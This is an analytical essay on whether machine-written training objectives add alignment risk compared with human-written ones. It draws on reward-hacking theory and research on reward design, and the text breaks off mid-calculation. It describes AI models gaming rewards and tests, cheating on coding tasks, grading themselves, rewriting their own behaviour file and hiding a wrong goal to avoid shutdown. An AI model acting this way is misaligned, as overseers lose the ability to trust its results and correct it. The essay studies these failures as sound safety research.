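# The Added Alignment Risk of Machine-Written Training Objectives Compared with Human-Written Ones

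## What a training objective is and who can write one

Developers train many AI systems by scoring what the systems do and adjusting them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Whatever produces the score is the training objective. It can be a reward function (a formula or program that returns a number), a suite of software tests, a written rubric, or a second model that grades the behaviour. People have usually written these objectives, but AI systems now write a growing share. How much this shift matters is an open question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. One view is that it adds little risk, because models already learn to exploit the objectives that people write. The opposing view is that it takes human intent out of the process, lets developers produce objectives faster than anyone can check them, and makes the objectives harder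 to read.

### Reinforcement learning

The training method discussed here is reinforcement learning. A model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, such as running code or clicking buttons. It makes several attempts, and a grader scores each one. The training algorithm then uses the scores to update the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the strategies behind the higher-scoring attempts become more likely. Barber and Denain describe current practice with language models this way in an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, for which they interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the companies that supply them.

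Researchers call the model under training the policy, a rule that turns situations into actions. An environment is a training task together with the code or judge that scores attempts at it. The part that decides whether an answer is right is called the checker, or verifier. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating environments automatically, describes the simplest case, in which the checker V returns a reward r = V(a) of 1 if the answer a is correct and 0 if it is not. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and three answers pass. Training then makes answers like those three more likely and answers like the other five less likely. Because only the score enters the calculation, an answer that passes by luck or by a trick is reinforced as much as one that properly solves the task.

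This method uses up tasks. Some widely used algorithms learn by comparing attempts at the same task, so they have no difference to learn from if all eight attempts pass or all eight fail. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new tasks at the right difficulty, and Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of one task at $200 to $2,000. Much of the appeal of machine authorship is the prospect of a cheaper supply. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), a paper on combining environments into harder ones, says that systems that use a language model to generate environments and checkers have cut the cost of building them by hand.

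### Proxies and reward hacking

Designers can rarely write a checker that captures their intended goal for a model, so they train it on a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, lists everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code.

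The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where r\* is the true worth of output y in situation x and r̃ is the score that the training objective gives it. A gap does not always cause harm. A score that was always twice the true worth would still rank all outputs correctly, so a model trained on it would learn the right things. The gap causes harm when a worse output scores higher than a better one. In reward hacking, also called specification gaming, training finds such outputs and the policy shifts toward behaviour that raises r̃ and lowers r\*. Wang and colleagues argue that stronger optimisation makes this more likely because it pushes the policy toward unusual outputs, where nobody had reason to check that the score still tracked the goal.

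In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a well-known example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They wanted a reinforcement learning agent to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that points were a good enough measure of racing performance. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

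People made every part of that objective. The game's designers wrote the scoring, and OpenAI's researchers chose to train on it. The rule, which gave points for targets, was also easy to understand. The flaw came from the combination of that rule and the placement of the targets, and the researchers discovered it only by training an agent.

### Five degrees of delegation

Writing an objective involves deciding what counts as success, writing code that measures it, judging individual attempts, and turning scores into changes in the model. Developers can hand some of these jobs to a machine and keep the rest, which gives at least five arrangements.

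1. People write everything. In *RLVE* (2025), a collection of hand-engineered environments, the checker for a Sudoku puzzle tests whether the answer satisfies every constraint of the puzzle.
2. People set the fitness function, the outer measure by which they compare candidate rewards, and a machine writes the reward itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write reward code for simulated robots.
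3. A machine writes tasks and checkers, and people set the rules for admitting them to training. In EvoEnv, the system that Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Build the Environment*, built, a model writes small Python programs that pose problems (sorting a list, for instance) and score the answers.
4. The model's own judgement is the reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained models that answered a question, graded their own answer and received the grade as reward.
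5. The reward or the update rule is itself learned. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to serve as the rule by which other agents learn.

The order is only roughly one of increasing delegation, because the arrangements hand over different jobs. Oh and colleagues automated the step from scores to learning, but their agents still took their rewards from games that people had written. A model that grades itself may learn by a conventional rule and still control the score it learns from. Africa and Ting call the resulting danger wireheading, in which the agent manipulates the measurement and neglects the task. They treat it as a special case of reward hacking with a different remedy. A better specification can repair an ordinary loophole, but preventing wireheading requires keeping the reward signal out of the agent's reach. This relies on an external check, meaning evidence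 of correctness that the model under training cannot alter, such as known answers or frozen code.

Some common methods fit more than one category on this list. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their preferences, so the reward model is a learned network trained on human judgements. If an AI judge replaces those people, the mathematics stays the same, but the network learns from the AI's judgements instead.

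The line between human-written and machine-written is no longer clear either. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees worried about how to make sure that contractors paid to write tasks were not "just using LLMs". Another complained that suppliers who build replicas of websites for training tend to have an AI write the code and end up with a buggy, useless site. Experiments allow the clearest comparison between human and machine authors, because the researchers know who wrote what.

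### The argument that the author adds little risk

The case for relaxed acceptance of machine-written objectives runs as follows.

1. Human-written objectives already fail: models trained on them learn to score well without doing what the designers intended.
2. They fail because they are proxies, and every practical training objective is a proxy, whoever wrote it.
3. The same testing and monitoring catches flaws in either kind.
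4. Therefore, moving from human to machine authors adds little alignment risk.

Few would dispute that human-written objectives fail, and the boat is one of many cases. Reward hacking also persists in current models, though the best of them do much less of it. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, on a benchmark by the security startup Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, while models from several other developers had rates of 10% or more. These results are good evidence that the problem continues, but they don't show whether human-written or machine-written objectives cause more of it, because they describe finished models that may well have been trained on both.

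A survey by Wang and colleagues supports the claim about proxies. It compares three families of objective: reward models learned from human preferences, AI judges, and programmatic checkers such as unit tests. All three reduce a complex goal to a simple score, and the survey concludes that "the core instability is not the specific reward source". This seems right, but a shared cause of failure does not imply equal rates of failure. Two authors can both write imperfect proxies while one makes twice as many mistakes, or more serious ones. The conclusion requires human-written and machine-written objectives to be roughly equally bad, and that does not follow from both being proxies.

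A good deal therefore depends on testing and monitoring. The argument is clearly strong here, because many safeguards work the same way whoever wrote the objective. Barber and Denain's interviewees describe models that cheat on coding tasks by looking up the solution or by opening later versions of the code where the bug is already fixed. A reviewer can try those tricks before training starts, and a monitor can flag them during training, whether a person or a machine wrote the task. The share of flaws these safeguards catch may still differ, because it depends on how many objectives need review and how well the reviewers understand them.

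### Three reasons the author might matter

The most direct objection to machine-written objectives is that they can lose human intent. A person writing a checker has to settle cases that the task description left open, and does so with the task's purpose in mind. A model making the same choices relies on its own approximation of that purpose. Wang and colleagues argue that when AI judges replace human annotators, training aims at a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values, rather than of the values themselves, and the policy can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots and biases. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that revise their own methods of improvement. It notes that a system that also revises its own evaluation criteria can score higher without performing better. How much intent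 is lost depends on how much say people keep over what counts as success. They still decide this if they control the fitness function, even if a machine writes every line of the reward, but they have very little say if they let a model grade itself.

Another objection is that machines may write training objectives faster than reviewers can check them. According to Barber and Denain's interviewees, a grader rarely resists reward hacking on the first pass, and one founder said that checking it takes "many many iterations". Suppliers named quality control at scale as their main bottleneck even with human contractors doing much of the work. Machine authors speed up the writing, but unless checking speeds up too, the backlog moves to the reviewers. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports a similar problem at Anthropic, which found in spring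 2026 that it was creating environments faster than it could verify that they worked. The objection therefore holds only where automated checks can't keep up with the writing.

Legibility, finally, is how well people can tell, by reading or testing an objective, what it will reward. It varies widely among machine-written objectives. A sorting checker in Python is as easy to read as one written by a person. A learned update rule is a neural network, and the one Oh and colleagues trained has agents make predictions whose meaning nobody specified in advance. Pu and colleagues add that a system able to modify its own auditing or rollback procedures can undermine the oversight meant to catch its mistakes. On the human side, a reward model trained on thousands of human preferences is also a network that no one can simply read, so machine authorship reduces legibility only where it replaces something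 more legible.

### Added risk

Added risk here means the difference in expected harm between two otherwise identical training efforts, one with machine-written objectives and one with human-written objectives. The debate over openly released AI models uses a similar idea, called "marginal risk". In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much models with publicly available weights increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. For example, a language model that can explain how a pathogen causes a pandemic is less alarming if an encyclopaedia contains the same information. Kapoor and colleagues found the risk analysis incomplete in six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined.

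Their treatment of existing defences applies here with little change. Email filters detect fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, and the claim that testing catches flaws from either kind of author rests on the same reasoning. But they also noted that the volume of AI-generated child abuse imagery might overwhelm the police resources available to deal with it, even though that defence also applies regardless of who made the material.

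Simple bookkeeping helps to keep such effects apart:

expected harm = number of objectives × share flawed × share of flaws uncaught × harm per uncaught flaw

Added risk is this product for the machine-written effort minus the product for the human-written one. "Otherwise identical" means that both efforts have the same model, intended goal, budget and reviewing staff. The number of objectives may differ, because machine authors produce more of them. The main effects would be of lost intent on the share flawed and the harm per flaw, of faster iteration on the number of objectives and the share uncaught, and of reduced legibility on the share uncaught. The argument for little added risk covers every factor except the number of objectives.

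Some invented figures show why that omission matters. Suppose people write 1,000 objectives, 10% of them have a flaw, and reviewers miss 20% of the flaws. Twenty flaws reach training. If a machine writes the 1,000 objectives instead and only 5% have a flaw, the number falls to 10. But if the machine writes 5,000 objectives at the same error rate, 50 flaws get through, even if reviewers check them all. If reviewers have time for only 1,000 of the 5,000, they catch 40 of the 250 flaws and 210 get through. That is more than ten times as many as with the human-written objectives, although the machine's error rate is half as high.

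Evidence on a single factor can mislead for the same reason. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a paper on machine-written web environments, found that only 48.6% of the tasks were workable. That share is very low, but it was measured before vetting, and an impossible task mostly wastes training time, whereas a loophole teaches the model to cheat. Estimating the added risk would also require the rate at which flaws survive vetting, the harm the remaining flaws do, and all the corresponding figures for human authors.

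The formula is an organising device, not a forecast. The arithmetic holds as long as harms add up and each factor is an average over what the previous one leaves, so the share uncaught is measured among flawed objectives and the harm per flaw among uncaught flaws. The factors may still depend on one another, so it isn't safe to change one and hold the others fixed. In the invented figures, for example, the share uncaught already depends on the number of objectives. Another dependence arises if the same model writes and reviews the objectives, because it may tend to overlook the same flaws it tends to introduce. Harm per flaw may also grow with the number of similar flaws. Wang and colleagues describe evidence that a policy rewarded for small shortcuts can learn a general strategy of influencing the evaluator instead of doing the task, and a thousand environments that share one author's blind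 spot would give it many chances to learn that strategy.

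## Theory and argument: why the author might or might not matter

The parity claim holds that human-written and machine-written objectives carry about the same risk. Its best support comes from theory. The main theorems about reward hacking start from a proxy and an intended goal, and they don't depend on who wrote the proxy. But proxies can share a weakness without being equally dangerous, so the details of the theorems matter.

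### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total it earns under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some pair π and π′ for which

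J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the intended goal and J₂ the proxy, this means that some change of policy raises J₂ while lowering J₁. A proxy can score a good policy and a bad one equally and still be unhackable, provided it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

Their first example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the three rooms equally. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while cleaning fewer rooms. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer, scores 0.

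This robot follows fixed plans. The paper's main theorem also covers policies that can act at random, and its result is much more restrictive. It applies when the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy and every slight adjustment of that policy's action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on the set, and neither values all the policies equally, then they must rank the policies identically. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current step. It holds however the environment responds to the agent's actions.

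An example with three policies is enough to show why randomness matters. Suppose a coding model can do one of three things with a broken program, and a test awards 1 point if the program works afterwards. The story and numbers are invented, but the ordering follows an example in the paper.

| Policy | True worth | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| A: repairs the program | 10 | 1 |
| B: leaves the program alone and explains the fault | 5 | 0 |
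| C: makes a change that causes further damage | 0 | 0 |

The test is unhackable among these three policies. It fails to distinguish B from C, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. It becomes hackable if we add a policy that does A a quarter of the time and C the rest. This policy has an average score of 0.25 and an average worth of 2.5. It outscores B, which is worth twice as much, so training on this test could replace an honest explanation with a gamble that usually does damage.

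Skalse and colleagues show that some natural restrictions don't help, because the theorem still applies if one considers only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that act almost without randomness. Limiting the policies to a finite list does help. As long as at least two policies on the list behave differently, some non-trivial proxy ranks the policies differently from the intended goal but is still unhackable.

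This is good but limited support for parity. The theorem is at least suggestive for language models, because they pick their words at random according to probabilities that training adjusts. It implies that a person's test suite and a machine's are almost certainly both hackable. But hackability is a yes-or-no property, and one badly ranked pair of policies is enough to establish it, however unlikely training is to reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and suggest that future work should weight it by the chance that training reaches the policies involved.

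The cleaning robot example shows that the yes-or-no answer doesn't measure how serious a designer's omission is. If the robot may act at random, the theorem implies that both incomplete rewards are hackable. But a robot that earns the maximum under the attic-and-bedroom reward leaves at least two rooms clean, while one that earns the maximum under the attic reward may leave only one clean.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) gives a definition that comes closer to capturing this difference. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward across the behaviour of some reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The coding test is not hackable by this definition, because a reference model that does A, B and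 C equally often has an average worth of 5, while the policy that maximises the test score always does A, which is worth 10. By this standard only some imperfect proxies are safe to optimise, so one author's objectives can be safe more often than another's.

### Errors that no author can prevent

A different argument for parity is that training misses its objective however well somebody writes it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the name Objective Satisfaction Assumption to the common belief that a trained model actually satisfies the objective it trained on. They reject the assumption by splitting the model's shortfall into three parts:

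shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a model of limited size cannot represent the best possible behaviour. Estimation error arises because developers train on a finite sample of situations, which may contain misleading patterns. One image model learned to associate insects with foliage and then failed on insects against unusual backgrounds. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best available settings. None of these errors can be negative, so the model satisfies the objective only if all three are zero, and in practice none of them is.

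Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their report, though it represents only their own views. They imagine a model that trains on hard puzzles and could cheat by hacking the program that checks its solutions. Good overseers catch this and give it a low reward. The developers hope the model learns not to cheat, but it might instead learn a false belief, such as that hacking the checker doesn't work. Both lessons produce the same behaviour in training. If the model later discovers the belief is false, it may start to cheat. The objective in this example is correct, and the model would fail because many goals fit the same rewarded behaviour.

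These errors would occur whether a human or a machine wrote the objective, which is a reason to expect similar risk from both. The author may still affect the size of the errors. Estimation error depends on the number and variety of training situations, and machine authors can supply many more of them. This could reduce the error if the extra situations are varied, but would help very little if they are all alike.

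Maier and colleagues then ask what happens when developers optimise heavily for a flawed score. They draw on mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about the discrepancy ξ = score − true worth. The outcome depends on how often extreme values of ξ occur compared with extreme values of true worth. More optimisation keeps helping if the highest scores come mostly from excellent models, but if they come mostly from large scoring errors, it selects for those errors. The score then stops tracking true worth, and in the worst cases true worth falls without limit as the score rises. The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions, so applying them to general-purpose AI is an extrapolation. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default. Because nobody can tell in advance when more optimisation will stop helping, they call for a limit on how far developers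 optimise.

This result supports parity between human and machine authors less than it seems to, because under it the danger depends on rare, large errors, and two authors with the same average error can differ greatly in those. A machine that makes half as many mistakes as a person could still be the worse author if it occasionally makes an enormous one. A careless person could also be worse than a consistent machine, and the theory doesn't indicate which case is more common.

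Small errors can also do a lot of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a little reward for an instrumental goal, something useful only as a step towards the real aim. In its main example, an agent that reaches the real aim earns a large reward M, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can earn more. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns an average of M/20 per step. If it takes 100 steps to earn each M (a figure chosen for illustration), pursuing the real aim earns an average of M/100 per step, so the best-scoring policy never reaches it. An audit that measured how far each author's scores were from the true ones could rate this proxy as nearly perfect.

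### What happens to attributes that a proxy leaves out

The second half of the best-known theorem on incomplete objectives bears directly on the question of who writes the objective, though the theorem is often cited as a general warning about AI. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that a designer cares about. The designer gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only J of them, where J < L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

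The example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, because attention and screen space are limited. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the proxy contains only those. With invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute, optimisation could go as follows.

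| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot does some good, because revenue was very low and a small loss of well-being mattered little. But the proxy omits diversity and well-being, so the robot keeps trading them for revenue and engagement until neither can fall any further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

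How bad this is depends on how low the minimum is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. One is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. The other is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds for every optimisation method and for whoever writes the proxy, since the paper uses "human" to mean any designer.

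Authorship starts to matter when Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow the designer to step in. At regular intervals, the designer looks at the state of the world and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. If the robot may waste resources without limit, stepping in later achieves nothing, and switching it off at once gives the best guaranteed result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an attribute missing from the proxy only to raise one that the proxy includes. The designer should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity for the proxy, meaning those that yield the most utility per unit of resources. As long as the robot stays close to the state in which the designer made this choice, every gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility.

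In the example, revenue has the highest sensitivity at the start and well-being the lowest, so trading some well-being for revenue is sensible. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and no trade helps. A designer who checks at that point stops the robot at a utility of 20, whereas a robot with a fixed proxy continues until utility falls to 14.1.

The guarantee holds only if, between checks, the robot stays inside the region where the current proxy is reliable. If the robot moves at a rate below ε and the designer checks every δ units of time, it can travel at most εδ between checks, so a robot that works ten times as fast needs checks ten times as often. The robot must also leave the designer able to change the proxy.

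The theorem leaves open whether people should keep writing the objectives. A machine could better meet its speed condition, since it could revise a proxy every hour where a committee of people might take a month. But the proof also needs a reviser that knows the current value of the attributes the proxy omits. A machine that has learned to treat recommendation quality as revenue plus engagement could rewrite its formula a thousand times while well-being falls to zero. A person who had forgotten well-being in the first draft would probably notice when users became miserable. The theorem thus gives lost intent a fairly precise meaning: machine revision adds risk to the extent that the machine is worse than people at noticing which omitted attributes have come to matter.

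### The writer's oversights and the policy's discoveries

None of these theorems gives the probability that a given policy will find the gaps a given writer leaves. Suppose a writer overlooks a certain loophole with probability 0.1, and the policy discovers a trick that exploits it during training with probability 0.5. Harm requires both, since the trick earns no reward if the writer has closed the loophole. The probability of both is 0.05 only if the two events are independent.

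| How the two events are related | Chance that the policy finds the trick if the loophole is open | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The policy finds only loopholes the writer closed | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The policy finds every loophole left open | 1 | 0.1 |

All three rows are consistent with the same error rate for the writer and the same discovery rate for the policy, but across 1,000 environments with one such loophole each, the expected number of exploited loopholes could be anything from 0 to 100. An experiment that measured only how often human and machine writers make mistakes would not detect this variation. For example, if a machine overlooks a loophole with probability 0.05 and a person with probability 0.1, but the policy finds all of the machine's missed loopholes and only half of the person's, the chance of harm is 0.05 for both.

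There are reasons to expect dependence if the writer and the policy are the same model or close relatives, but they point in opposite directions. The policy may fail to find a trick for the same reason that the writer did, which would bring the chance of harm towards 0. Or the writer may overlook the very shortcuts that both tend to take. A model that habitually writes code for the specific test cases might not classify this as cheating. It would then write a checker that allows it, and its copy would exploit the checker immediately. Wang and colleagues lean towards this more worrying possibility, arguing that evaluators and policies adapt to each other during training and often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

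The strength of training matters too. In general, if the writer overlooks the loophole with probability w and the policy finds the trick with probability f, then

max(0, w + f − 1) ≤ chance of harm ≤ min(w, f)

With w = 0.1 and f = 0.5, this range runs from 0 to 0.1. If longer training raises f to 0.95, the range narrows to between 0.05 and 0.1. A policy that searches almost everything will find most of what the writer left open, however similar the two are. Reinforcement learning can find a trick by accident and then reinforce it, so the argument that a model can't exploit what an identical model failed to imagine gets weaker as optimisation gets stronger.

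The dependence is most extreme when a model scores its own output, which has been proved to favour inflated grades under some conditions. A writer with aims of its own would create a different kind of dependence, because it could leave loopholes in the objective on purpose.

### Rewards that adapt to experience

Nobody seems to argue outright that machine-written objectives are as safe as human-written ones. Wang and colleagues come closest, but even they describe weaknesses specific to AI judges. The best-known optimistic case for handing part of the work to machines relies instead on correcting mistakes.

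Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that people limit what AI can learn when they judge its ideas before seeing the results. An expert who rates a cake recipe on paper, for example, can reward only ideas the expert already appreciates. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences, such as whether the person who ate the cake found it tasty. The reward function could be a neural network that selects and combines such signals to suit the user. For a user who asks to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the network over time, so the agent would optimise the measured signals from day to day, with human feedback as the top-level goal.

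People keep control of the fitness function in this design, and a machine fills in the detail below it. Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that moving away from human data may make systems harder to interpret. They think adaptation also makes misaligned rewards easier to fix. If a system began to maximise paperclips at everyone's expense, signs of human concern could change its reward function before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

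The omitted-attributes theorem is a good test of this proposal, which resembles the theorem's version with regular updates. Suppose the fitness reward omits the condition of the user's knees. The agent recommends more and more running, the user's knees begin to hurt, the user complains, and the reward function is updated to include joint pain. This works because the harm is visible to the user, gradual and reversible. It would work much less well for a heart condition with no early symptoms, or if the agent could raise the user's reported satisfaction without improving anything else. The proposal is plausible for harms like knee pain, but Silver and Sutton say little about the other cases.

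Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, replied that the plan fails more fundamentally. Byrnes, who works on alignment for this type of agent, imagines the adaptive reward as a choice among functions that combine 100 measurable signals, such as body mass index or company profits. He calls this space a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if every function in it would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously, a clever method of choosing among them would not help.

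Byrnes also doubts that developers will remain able to correct a bad reward. Today, a developer who sees a boat going in circles can add waypoints to the reward or remove the targets, then train again. He expects this debugging to work for a good while, but to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat the developer's intervention as another obstacle. An agent with the wrong goal would then have reason to hide it until nobody can switch the agent off. In the omitted-attributes model, this means the designer can no longer change the proxy.

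However, Byrnes's objection applies equally to a reward function that a person writes by hand, because he says that nobody, including him, knows what reward function to write for such an agent. He does think that a solution probably exists, partly because some very capable and ambitious people have good values. His argument concerns future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He regards language models as different because they acquire many of their habits by imitating human text.

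The disagreement is therefore about whether any reward now available is safe for a powerful agent and how long people can keep correcting mistakes, and it has little to do with who writes the reward. If Silver and Sutton are right about correction, machine authorship under human feedback may add little risk because people will fix the errors. It may also add little if Byrnes is right, because a human-written reward would fail too.

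### Search without a fixed objective

The clearest theoretical arguments against parity between machine-written and human-written objectives come from work on open-ended AI, meaning systems that keep producing new things without a fixed target. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish between the experimenter's ideal objective, the explicit incentives that drive the search, and the incentives of any agents the search produces. In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective; someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions might eventually produce something good.

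Ecoffet and colleagues' main case is biological evolution. It explicitly rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced intelligent human beings. People act on hunger and desire rather than pursuing reproduction, and those drives can misfire badly when food is plentiful. Ecoffet and colleagues infer that such an indirect process is harder to control and that its safety problems "may be more challenging than in directed search". They don't regard every departure from the incentive as a failure, since much of what people value, such as art and justice, exists because human beings did not stick to maximising reproduction.

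The position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment is a distinct problem for open-ended systems because they have no fixed, human-designed objective for their behaviour to match. On this view, values arise from the dynamics of the whole process and can change as it runs. The paper formalises the problem as a case where an observer approves a system's output because its expected misalignment is below a threshold ε, but a later output exceeds ε by the same observer's standards. It cites a report that the agent OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and that people noticed the resulting drift two weeks later.

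The formal condition is weaker than the example. It specifies that approval can expire but not how often, and approval can also expire when people revise an objective by hand. But when people revise by hand, a person decides on each revision and has an occasion to look at it. The OpenClaw case is convincing because nobody had that occasion.

The argument from open-endedness barely applies to a language model that writes reward code under a fitness function that people set, because that is still a directed search. The argument is strong when the machine also sets the criteria for progress.

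Barnett and Gillen offer a reason to think that developers will drift in that direction. They consider AI that could carry out research on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Such a system would have to learn many new facts and skills, and somebody would have to decide which. A person could decide only by understanding both the research problem and what the system still couldn't do, which would slow the work to roughly the speed of human research. The likely compromise is that the system proposes what to learn next and the person agrees. Barnett and Gillen argue that if the person doesn't understand the problem, the system is "using the human as a puppet", although the person may still block something obviously harmful.

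Barnett and Gillen's argument concerns the choice of what to learn, which is close but not identical to the choice of what to reward. Whether it applies also depends on how difficult the work is. A reviewer can test a sorting checker on a few lists without deferring to anyone, but a reviewer of a rubric for new results in physics may have little choice but to defer. Where the argument applies, it undermines a common way of classifying training efforts, because an objective that a human has approved can still be machine-written for every practical purpose.

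### Small added risk and large total risk

The worse human-written objectives are, the easier it is to defend the claim that machine-written ones are about equally risky. If a training effort with human-written objectives had a 99% chance of ending badly, machine authorship could raise that by at most one percentage point. That small increase should not reassure anyone, because the risk would already be so high.

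The same gap appears with milder numbers. Suppose the chance of a seriously misaligned model is 20% with human-written objectives and 21% with machine-written ones. The machine adds little risk, but training on its objectives is still dangerous, because a 21% chance of serious misalignment is very high. Being no worse than current practice is a reason to use machine-written objectives only if current practice is acceptable.

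A defender of parity can reply that a developer who will train the model anyway, and only has to choose who writes the objectives, should weigh the extra percentage point against the savings. The other 20 points are a reason for better testing and monitoring, which would help with both kinds of objective. This reply is correct as far as it goes, and it is the reason to study added risk at all.

But the reply assumes that the developer would otherwise run the same training with human authors, and this will often be false. People in the industry quote prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, so 50,000 human-written tasks would cost between $10 million and $100 million. A developer who can't afford that must choose between training on 50,000 machine-written tasks and doing much less training. If the alternative is much less training, machine authorship is responsible for far more than one percentage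 point, because most of the training wouldn't happen without it. A comparison between human and machine authors also leaves out the option of limiting optimisation, as Maier and colleagues propose.

A developer who compares each change only with the arrangement just before it can also miss a large total increase in risk. The developer might first let a machine write the tasks, then the checkers, then the rules for admitting them. If every change adds one percentage point, ten of them raise the risk from 20% to 30%, although each one looked negligible when the developer approved it.

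## The record of human-specified objectives in real training

Theory shows that human-written objectives can fail, but comparing them with machine-written ones requires knowing how often people write flawed objectives, how often models learn to exploit those flaws, and how much harm follows when nobody notices. The cleanest data on human authors come from a toy problem, and most reports from large-scale training leave out who or what wrote the objective.

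### How experts design rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, which means writing a reward, training an agent on it and adjusting the reward based on how the agent behaves. To see how well this works, the researchers gave 30 people with training in the field, most of them doctoral students, an hour to design a reward for a simple game.

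The game, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Eating prevents hunger for only one step, so the agent has to keep eating. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it must walk back to the water. Participants wrote the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

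Because the game has an exact goal, Booth and colleagues could compute the best policy under each submitted reward and check whether it was also best for the goal. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants wrote a reward that failed in at least one layout of a very simple game.

One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for neither. The numbers follow a reasonable ranking of the four states, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids that the study used, and the agent gets ten steps of eating before it becomes thirsty. A round trip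 then earns

9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

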